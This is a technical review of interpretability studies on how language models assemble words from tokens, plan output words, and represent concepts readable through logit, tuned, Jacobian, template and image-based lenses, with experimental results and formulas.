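They removed the directions of the recoverable tokens from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but removing their directions there caused most of the drop in accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that the words recovered in the early layers are a necessary step in understanding the text.

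The timing is less conclusive than it looks because starting the intervention earlier also changes more layers. Qwen2.5 7B presents another difficulty because it has separate input and output matrices. The researchers detected words with the input embeddings but removed directions taken from the output matrix. In other models with separate matrices, a token's two vectors are almost at right angles. If the same is true of Qwen, they removed a different direction from the one in which they had found the word.

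In a second intervention, which doesn't depend on choosing a direction, Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the letters of the same word and left all other attention in place. Blocking it in the first five layers made the models recover fewer words, and accuracy fell most when the blocking began early. In one example, they asked for the capital of France and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still predicted capitals, but it was uncertain which country's.

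### Assembled words and their meanings

When po|or and "poor" lead to nearly the same vector and the same predictions, the representation has become largely independent of how the tokenizer splits the word. This is a limited form of abstraction, and it is incomplete, since the least canonical fifth of splits usually leads to different predictions.

A representation of the written word alone could also pass these tests. "Bank" is spelled the same whether it refers to a river or to money, and the assembled vector could pass without distinguishing the two meanings. Busigin and Pinter's probe results suggest that it may not distinguish them at first. At Layer 2, a direction fitted on isolated words worked almost as well on words in sentences, which they attribute to the last token containing little information about the surrounding context by then.

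The questions about capitals show that the model uses the assembled word to retrieve facts about the thing the word names. But the experiments never compare two words with the same meaning, so a model that represented "sofa" and "couch" completely separately could produce all of these results.

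## Interventions at the output end: how a representation becomes the next token

A model's late layers have to turn its representation of what it is about to write into scores for the next token. If this reverses how the early layers assemble a word from its tokens, experiments should reveal a step that takes the intended word and the token just written and produces the next token. Most experiments at the output end have been broader. Researchers have deleted and reordered whole layers, sorted late neurons by their effect on the logits, and changed which word a model was preparing to write.

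### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured how much a model depends on each of its layers, without any retraining. They either deleted a layer, so that the stream passed through unchanged, or swapped it with its neighbour, so that Layer 9, for example, ran before Layer 8. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. To compare the new predictions with the original ones, they used the share of top predictions that stayed the same and the KL divergence,

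KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

which is zero when two probability distributions p and q are identical and grows as they move apart.

Individual middle layers mattered little. Lad and colleagues report that models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token after a layer was deleted or swapped with another. That range can't include the first layer, because either change to it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of their steps can run in either order.

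Interventions at the two ends had different effects, although both did greater damage, which seems to fit the symmetry that the mirror claim predicts. Without a working first layer, every model spread its probability over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. An earlier experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found an even clearer difference. Only the very first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer hardly raised perplexity.

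The first and last layers could also be sensitive to deletion for reasons unrelated to words. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the embedding and depends only on the current token. If so, deleting it damages whole-word tokens as much as fragments, and the damage is little evidence of how models join fragments together. This agrees with the patching results for Llama 2-7B, where the joining began only in Layer 1. When a middle layer is deleted, many later layers remain to compensate, but none follow the last layer. We would therefore expect deletions near the output to do more damage even if the late layers did the same kind of work as the middle ones.

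### Four stages instead of three

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on 16 models from five families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed four stages instead of the three in the common account.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines nearby tokens into words and names | Attention favors nearby tokens; the first layer is indispensable |
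| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning do best, but predictions are still vague |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise particular tokens appear; uncertainty falls |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer useful and settles the probabilities | Neurons that lower particular tokens appear; MLP outputs grow |

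The evidence for the second stage includes a probe that identifies whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the five models that Lad and colleagues plotted, accuracy stayed roughly between 50% and 65%, and chance is 50%, so the probe detected the distinction only weakly at any depth.

To see when the prediction forms, they multiplied the stream at each layer by W_U, as if the model ended there, and calculated the entropy of the resulting probabilities. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. It stayed high through the first half of the models' layers and then declined steadily. By this measure, the move towards a token takes up about half of the layers, whereas Busigin and Pinter found that models assemble split words mostly in the first 6–30%. However, the measure detects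 only what is already aligned with W_U, so the entropy would still be high if a middle layer determined the next token but stored it in other directions, which might happen.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* is slightly more cautious, replacing the earlier text's "framework" with a "hypothesis". It also renames the last stage "residual calibration".

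### Neurons that raise tokens and neurons that lower them

The third and fourth stages depend largely on two types of MLP neuron. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, as Geva and colleagues did, gives the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens and leaves the rest almost unchanged, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a small set.

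Lad and colleagues identified both types from the weights, using two statistics of that list. With x for the neuron's effect on a token, μ for the average effect and σ for the standard deviation,

skewness = mean of (x − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Suppose a neuron raises the logits of 100 tokens by 1 and leaves the other 9,900 in the vocabulary unchanged. The distribution of its effects across the vocabulary has a skewness of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. If it lowers the same 100 logits instead, the kurtosis stays at 98 and the skewness becomes −9.8. High kurtosis therefore indicates that a neuron affects a few tokens much more than the rest, and the sign of the skewness shows whether it raises or lowers them.

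Across the 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear about halfway through the layers and were most common about 85% of the way through. They then became rarer, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. The proportions varied a lot between model families. In the best of Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of a layer's neurons were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, five to eight times the proportions in GPT-2.

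The intermediate predictions approached the final ones fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common. This is a correlation, and counting neurons by their weights doesn't show how much the model relies on them. Prediction neurons also include much more than re-tokenization neurons. A SoLU neuron that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely would count, but so would one that makes "coffee" and "tea" more likely whenever the text is about drinks.

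Lad and colleagues tested whether prediction and suppression neurons work as a group. They trained probes on the activations of 32 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions, and groups of prediction neurons did better than any neuron alone. So the information is spread over several neurons. But many tokens that end in "-ing" are whole words, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the grammar requires a participle, without information about how the model spells a particular word.

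### What sharpening has in common with assembling a word

The best causal evidence for the last stage comes from running layers twice. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five neighbouring layers and ran each layer twice in a row. Doing this in the second half of the model lowered the final entropy relative to the unmodified model. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores, which they think is probably due to clearer predictions.

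The late layers can evidently make a prediction more confident, but that differs from working out the next piece of a word. In its simplest form, sharpening multiplies every logit by some β greater than 1:

p_k ∝ exp(β z_k)

Suppose the model has just written "st", and the logits are 3 for "rag" and 2 for "ill". "Rag" is about 2.7 times as probable as "ill", or 7.4 times with β = 2. The sharpening increases the lead "rag" already had. It uses no information about stragglers, and would work the same way on a choice between "the" and "a".

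Assembly, by contrast, adds information that the position didn't have. For example, when "poor" is split into po|or, attention brings "po" to the position of "or". Both operations reduce the number of possibilities, but they have little else in common.

Suppression neurons could have a more specific role in producing a word's tokens in the right order. A representation of "stragglers" might make "st", "rag" and "glers" all more likely at once, and some late component would then have to suppress the tokens that should come later. This would be re-tokenization in the full sense, but the experiments by Lad and colleagues don't test for it. Their new name for the stage, "calibration", suggests a more general function. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) similarly describes late layers that correct the model's confidence after its answer is settled.

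### Choosing a word before writing towards it

Other experiments look for the word itself before the model has written any of it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the model's MLPs with a large set of labelled features, to trace which features contributed to the word "rabbit".

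Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the poem's two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them. When the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the likely last word of the second line changed. The same intervention had no effect at any other token. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

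The rest of the line changed too. A second line about books stacked to the ceiling became one about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green". In another poem, the researchers injected the "rabbit" feature but the line ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature carries information about the animal as well as the word, although this is a single example. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

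Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, linear probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the newline than from the first token of the second line. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies, so the information at the newline seems specific to rhyming.

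Ma and Rui then patched in the stream vector from a run on a first line with a different rhyme, and checked whether the second line took up that rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching at the newline worked best at Layer 33, where the second line took up the new rhyme in 63% of samples. Results for the five pairs of prompts ranged from 40% to 90%. Patching was effective at the last word of the first line until around Layer 30, and at the newline after that. Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer from the word to the newline. When they isolated the path from the rhyme word through these heads to the newline, that path alone shifted the rhyme in 57% of samples.

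In all the other models, patching the newline had almost no effect. These models continued to use the last word of the first line during generation, even though probes could detect the rhyme at the newline in the larger models. *What's the plan?* also found that steering (adding a chosen vector to the stream) can change the rhyme in many models. So rhyming doesn't require a plan stored at the newline, and a successful probe there doesn't show that the model uses such a plan.

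Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so the vector Gemma uses might hold only the sound "-ight" and not a chosen word such as "night". The results for Claude are better evidence that the model chose a specific word, because the researchers injected particular words and those words usually appeared.

To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs information about how the next word begins. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced features in the Qwen-3 models and found some for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features that make the same word more likely. When the model had to choose between Spanish "el" and "la", the active features were ones that respond to the English word for the coming noun. When the model chose correctly, more of the estimated influence on "an" passed through the features for the planned word. Even models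 that did badly on these tasks had such features, so representing the word is not enough to get the article right.

The choice of "st" as the first token of "stragglers" poses a similar problem. These experiments make it plausible that a model can represent the word at that point, but they don't show how it then produces "rag" and "glers". It might store the word once and attend back to it in each pass, as Gemma 3 27B does with the rhyme, or work the word out again from the context, as the other models seem to. The planned word in the carrot couplet also appears to have been a single token, so the model didn't have to produce it over several tokens.

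### Writing a word in several pieces

The closest thing to a causal test of spelling is an experiment on copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy a whole word or name from earlier in the text. In one example, the word is "waxwing", split into w|ax|wing. The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeats the same random tokens followed by "w". A second version replaces the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so the model has nothing to copy.

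They then copied one head's output from the intact version into the altered one, at the last random token before "w". They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", which the model predicts only at the following position:

score = average of [P(second token, with patch) − P(second token, without patch)]

Both runs contain "w", so an increase can't come from the model's tendency to write "ax" after "w". The head must have supplied information about the rest of the word before the model had processed "w". The idea of looking two tokens ahead came partly from Future Lens, a 2023 study by Pal and colleagues of how much a single hidden state reveals about later tokens.

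Feucht and colleagues tested four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 names, and found such heads mostly in the early-middle layers. The heads tended to attend to the last token of a multi-token name, where the early layers assemble it. When the researchers replaced the names with random tokens, the largest effect on the second token was at most a third as big, so the heads seem to respond more strongly to meaningful units than to arbitrary strings. These heads also differ from the ones that copy one token at a time. After the researchers disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama 2-7B, the model paraphrased a passage it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

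This is good evidence that one component can carry enough of a word to influence its second token. It doesn't identify the later components that turn "waxwing" plus "w" into "ax". Many of the names also have several words, like "Paul Chambers", so the second token may be the start of a surname, and producing it would then be more like recalling a name than spelling a word.

A single vector may also not contain a name's full spelling. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to write out a name from one internal vector and concluded that the last token's vector doesn't, in general, contain the whole name. "Mandelbrot", which the tokenizer splits into Mand|el|bro|t, is much harder to recover than "France". When a model generates text normally, it needs less information from that one vector, because it can also attend to the context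 and to the tokens it has already written.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compared character strings that only just made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that only just missed. Models gave significantly more probability to strings that had their own token than to strings they had to write in pieces, and the difference grew during training. The study measured only outputs, so it doesn't show where the difference arises. It could arise in the late layers, if they are worse at turning a represented word into several tokens than into one, or earlier, if a model forms better representations of words that have their own token. Most of the models were small and trained only on English.

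No published study appears to trace how a model spells out a word the way Busigin and Pinter traced how it reads one. Such a study could use two contexts that call for different words with the same first token. After the model has written "st" in both, the current token is the same but the word to be completed differs. Copying one component's output at a time between the runs would show which attention heads bring in the word and which MLPs turn it into the next token, "rag".

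The way of scoring would matter, because a word takes several passes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes two options. Next-token patching measures the effect on each token while assuming that the model has already produced the correct earlier ones, so it would test the step from "st" to "rag" in isolation. Joint-token patching measures the effect on the probability of the whole sequence,

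P(t₁, …, t_n) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(t_n | t₁, …, t_{n−1})

and so would include the choice of the first token.

Lad and colleagues measured how similar the layers' outputs are using CKA, a method that checks whether inputs with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in another. They found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar outputs. But comparing layers at a single position doesn't test the mirror claim, because the first and last layers deal with different tokens there. A fair test would compare the late layers at "st" with the early layers at the next position, where the model reads "rag", and would also have to show that their operations are opposites.

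The evidence for the output half of the mirror claim is therefore weaker than that for the input half. The table compares the two ends.

| | Input end | Output end |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Combines a word's tokens at its last position | Turns the model's representation into scores for one next token |
| Depth | First 6–30% of layers, according to Busigin and Pinter | Gradual from about the midpoint, according to Lad and colleagues |
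| Components | A few attention heads, followed by MLPs | Prediction neurons, then suppression neurons; how heads and MLPs share the work of spelling is unknown |
| Causal evidence | Copying Layer 1's attention output closed 53% of the gap between failed and successful splits | Feucht and colleagues raised the probability of a name's second token by patching one head; repeating late layers made predictions more confident |
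| Swapping the outermost layer with its neighbour | Catastrophic in every model tested | Catastrophic in some models, mostly harmless in GPT-2 |
| Tokens involved | All of the word's tokens, already known | One token per pass, chosen from many possible ones |

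## Reading the middle layers through the vocabulary

Researchers mainly use three lenses to find out what the middle-layer vectors represent. Each lens converts a vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The lenses are based on different assumptions about what the remaining layers do, so they can produce different lists for the same vector.

### Three lenses

The logit lens treats an intermediate vector h as if it were the model's final vector:

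logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were often nonsense. In later layers, they had the right part of speech or style, and after that they became better guesses at the next token. For example, one early guess after "GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive".

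The post also tested something close to the mirror claim. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the lens can show whether a vector still resembles the current token. Most of that resemblance disappeared after the first layer, though the current token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that resemble the input to late layers that resemble the output. The result agrees with the sharp rotation that Chang and Bergen later measured in the first layer of another GPT-2 model.

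The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the same directions as the last layer. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then fail. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with output vectors A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the remaining layers turn every vector by 90 degrees anticlockwise. If h = (1, 0), the logit lens gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, but the model turns h into (0, 1) and predicts B.

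The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a correction for each layer ℓ:

tuned lens: softmax(W_U norm(M_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training chooses the matrix M_ℓ and the fixed vector b_ℓ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derives its correction from the model's own computation. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. The researchers calculated how the final vectors at positions t′ respond to the layer's vector at position t, and averaged over 1,000 texts:

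J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens: softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Because t′ can be a later position, a direction scores highly for a token if it tends to make the model produce that token now or later. In the example, J_ℓ is the rotation, so J_ℓ h = (0, 1) and the lens ranks B first, as a well-trained tuned lens would.

The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens differ when the model reaches its answer through an intermediate step. One question required Claude to identify Mars before answering "red". As depth increased, the Jacobian lens's top-ranked word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. It is trained to match the model's final predictions, so it can return the answer without showing the intermediate step. The Jacobian lens averages over many unrelated texts, and in most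 of those, a vector for Mars presumably makes the word "Mars" more likely, not "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but before 58% depth it returned fragments such as "vah".

On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the most steps in all six, and the tuned lens generally recovered the fewest. The order reversed for next-token prediction. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. A lens can therefore predict a model's output fairly well while revealing nothing about the vector it translates.

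### Three blocks of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a lens vector, the direction at layer ℓ for one vocabulary token. The Anthropic researchers compared how the lens vectors were arranged relative to one another across 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The layers formed three blocks, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

In the first block, the readouts looked almost random. In the middle block, the same token tended to stay on top across several neighbouring positions, as we would expect if the content were more about a topic or task than about individual tokens. In the last block, the top token again changed from position to position and usually matched the next token the model would output.

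These boundaries are approximate. The researchers say that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper, that other models change more gradually, and that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle block too. The blocks are also far from symmetrical, since the first takes up over a third of the depth and the last less than a tenth. Lad and colleagues used the logit lens on other models and placed the start of the move towards the output much earlier, at about the midpoint.

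The middle block can contain the steps of a calculation in order. While Sonnet 4.5 silently evaluated 3² − 2, "nine" appeared before "seven". When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 first ranked first at about 71% depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

To check whether a model uses these intermediate results, the researchers swapped one concept for another. Let V have the lens vectors of the two concepts as its columns. The method first finds how much of each vector h contains,

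c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, then exchanges the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

If the two lens vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then h = (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5). Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. When researchers replaced the vector for "spider" inside the model with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. These swaps took effect about 17 points of depth earlier than swaps of the answers, which suggests that they didn't work merely because the vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8". The model seems to use the animal to find the number.

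### How much of a vector the vocabulary covers

There are more lens vectors than dimensions in the stream, so any vector can be written as a combination of them. The researchers therefore measured how much of a vector a few of them could account for. They added lens vectors one at a time and stopped when the next one improved the fit less than random directions did. In the middle block, they typically stopped after about 25. These vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

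The 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared near the top of the readout at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared while the model was still reading the first few words, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model may have represented the category itself, which the lens could show only as a list of words in that category.

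The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of a "global workspace" in the brain, which gave the paper its title. In *External commentary*, an invited collection published with the paper, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that reading through output tokens may have inflated the count, because several tokens can describe one object or scene.

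The vocabulary-readable part of a concept's representation is small, but it strongly affects which concept the model names. In one experiment, the prompt asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers represented each concept by the model's average response to "Tell me about" that concept, compared with its responses to others. They split this vector into a readable part, which 16 lens vectors could reproduce, and a remainder. The readable part held 6–7% of the variance. They then used each part separately, or pure lens vectors, to swap the chosen concept for another. A swap counted as a success if the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers.

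A second experiment used two-step questions. The researchers averaged vectors from different prompts that implied the same unspoken concept. They split the average in the same way, this time with 25 lens vectors that explained about 10–15% of its variance. In this experiment, success meant that the answer belonging to the new concept became the model's first choice.

| Vectors swapped | Naming a category member | Answering a two-step question |
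|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Readable part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row reports a test of whether the remainder works by changing the readable part in later layers. When the researchers blocked those changes, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on output words and the test then measures an output word. The two-step questions are better evidence because the expected answer is a different word from the concept. The remainder also had a clearly larger role in those questions.

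Scaling probably doesn't explain why the remainder did worse than the readable part in the naming test. The researchers made all the swapped vectors equally long, which may have put the remainder at a disadvantage, since the remainder of a concept vector is naturally nearly four times as long as its readable part. But in a related experiment, they injected concepts and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought, and the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength of the readable part.

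### Which tasks fail without the readable part

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the intervention wouldn't simply block the word the model was about to write.

The removal barely affected five kinds of task, even when it covered the widest range of layers: multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is acceptable. The model fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on seven others: two-step questions, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a Caesar cipher, and trivia questions. Its accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write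 out the steps than when it had to answer at once.

The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. Trivia questions don't fit this interpretation neatly, since many require only a single fact. The tasks also divide roughly into those that involve choosing or judging material already in the prompt and those that require producing new words. We might expect removing directions that promote words to impair the second group most. However, mathematics with written steps also requires new words, and performance on it held up fairly well, so word production can't be the whole explanation.

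Experiments that use the same information in different tasks support the researchers' interpretation more directly. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage.

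The separation was even clearer when the model counted characters. The model can break lines at a suitable width, which requires some representation of the current line's length. While it was breaking lines, no number tokens appeared in the readouts, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number tokens appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently use a quantity in its middle layers without representing it in a form that the lens translates into a number.

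Grammatical tense gives similar results. Past-tense sentences shifted the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, even after the researchers removed the vocabulary-readable part of the probe. The word "past" remained far down the lens rankings. So a representation can capture a property shared by many different sentences even when it lies outside the vocabulary-readable part.

### What comes from the model and what from the lens

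A lens can return only vocabulary tokens, so a sensible list of tokens doesn't show that the model computes in words. The swap experiments are more informative because they show that the model can use a direction labelled "spider" to represent the animal in a later step. But the label may still be only the closest available word for what the model represents.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured how strongly each MLP responds to different directions. In the middle block, MLPs amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output vectors of single neurons barely more than random ones. Early in this block, MLPs responded even more strongly to some sparse autoencoder features, which don't have to correspond to single tokens. The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the directions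 the model actually uses.

One such feature responded to "strictly positive", "in the range of 0, 1" and "restricted by a half-plane". Its top lens tokens included "limit" and "limits", but it became active when the text involved a limit, whether or not the word was about to follow. After the researchers excluded features that promote the next token, at most about 15% of the remaining features aligned well with a few lens vectors. Many of the others tracked things like the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range.

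The nearly random readouts in the first block are harder to interpret. The early layers might contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian might fail to translate it. A small change to the earlier example shows how the lens could fail. Suppose the later layers turn h = (1, 0) anticlockwise in half of all contexts and clockwise in the other half. In the first half, the final vector is (0, 1), so B has the higher score. In the second, it is (0, −1), so A does. The two Jacobians cancel exactly:

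½ × [rows (0, −1) and (1, 0)] + ½ × [rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0)] = 0

The lens then gives both tokens the same score, although h helps determine the answer in every context. Vectors in early layers pass through more attention and MLP layers before the output, so their effects may well depend more on context. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of failure.

Other methods find a lot of information at these depths. The models Busigin and Pinter studied assembled split words well before the depth at which persistent abstract content becomes readable in Sonnet 4.5. Depths in different models may not correspond exactly, but an early layer can probably contain a whole word before that word becomes readable with the Jacobian lens.

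The researchers' main reply is an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries,

e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then measured where the resulting stream vector h_α lay on the line between the vectors for the two unmixed names:

share = (h_α − h_0) · (h_1 − h_0) / ‖h_1 − h_0‖²

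The share is 0 for a pure B and 1 for a pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α. From about 38% depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, most individual trials ended up close to one country or the other, so the mixture seems to resolve into one country at about the depth where the lens starts to work.

This is good evidence that something in the model changes near that depth, but it doesn't show that the early layers lack content that could be expressed in words. In the same experiment, unmixed country names appeared in the Jacobian lens within a few layers, and only the mixtures didn't appear until 38% of the depth. The sharpening was also spread over roughly 21–42% of the depth. And a model that selects one of two countries could still represent the selected one by its name.

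Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, independently replicated some of the results on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to the collection containing the comments by Dehaene and colleagues. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper hadn't shown that information enters the workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way. The Anthropic researchers then added analyses, including the one with ambiguous inputs. The two neuroscientists accepted that these pointed to limited capacity, but said it was still unclear whether the limits resembled those of the human workspace.

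### Concepts that need several tokens

The Jacobian lens has no vector for a word such as "blackmail" if the tokenizer splits it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, and the lens could show only the fragments "black" and "ext", the second presumably from "extortion".

The Anthropic researchers tried a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they collected passages that stopped just before w would naturally appear, and averaged the stream vectors at that point to get μ_w. With μ as the average over all words and Σ as the covariance of the vectors, the template is

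t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

The inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot anyway, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. This lens identified "blackmail" in the emails. It also worked for names. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped Tchaikovsky's template for Beethoven's, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names didn't produce this change.

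The Jacobian lens became much less accurate as the hidden concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about equally accurate. But the template lens learns from passages that lead up to a word, so it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Researchers also have to choose the words in advance.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid a fixed list. Their method, Concept Lens, first takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete them into possible concepts, given the original prompt. For example, "black" might become "black hole". To get a vector for each candidate C, they place it in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and continues with "The capital of France is Paris". They then combine the stream vectors from that continuation:

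v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

Here μ_t is the usual vector at position t, and the weights α_t add up to one. The method ranks candidates by how closely the effects of v_C, carried forward with the Jacobian, match those of the original vector.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 prompts, each with an unspoken concept of several tokens, using five open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the correct concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when the first step used the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% when it used another token-level method called R-lens. The template lens reached 21.7%. This criterion was fairly lenient because a top-ten rank at any layer in the model's middle band counted. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates themselves, the success rate rose to 80.2–98.8%, depending on the model and lens. The main difficulty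 is therefore suggesting the right concept, more than recognizing it.

In a control experiment in the same study, Gong and colleagues tested whether lens directions depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. They took 500 words that were single tokens in all five models and split each into two pieces, such as air|port. They then derived a vector from each split version and compared it with the Jacobian lens vectors of the 500 whole words. The correct word's vector was the most similar in 98.0–99.8% of cases. Using the direction of the first piece, or the average of both pieces, identified the correct word in at most 66.8% of cases.

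This is clear evidence that a direction labelled with the single token "airport" can also represent the word when the model reads it as two tokens, so the direction doesn't depend on that token being in the input. The correct direction only had to be more similar than 499 others, so the two vectors may not be identical. The weights α_t were also set using the lens vectors of other words, which may have helped.

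### Pictures instead of words

Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, avoid vocabulary readouts altogether by having the model draw what a vector represents. Their V-lens works with unified models, which process text and generate images within one system. It takes a stream vector from a word in a question, adjusts it to the typical centre and spread of vectors at another layer R, and puts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing":

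v = μ_R + s_R Dx / ‖Dx‖, where x = h − μ_ℓ

The matrix D rescales each entry of the vector to the usual spread at layer R, and s_R sets the typical distance from the average μ_R. The model's ordinary image generator then produces an image, so no separate decoder needs training.

Braun and colleagues wrote sixteen questions that describe an object without naming it, such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on, and kept those that each model answered correctly. The models answer "Africa" without mentioning an elephant, but they draw one when the V-lens uses the vector at "animal". At layer R, the vector at the last word of the description produced the right object in at least two thirds of the questions in all five models. With the same vectors, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses placed the object among their top ten words in at most four questions per model.

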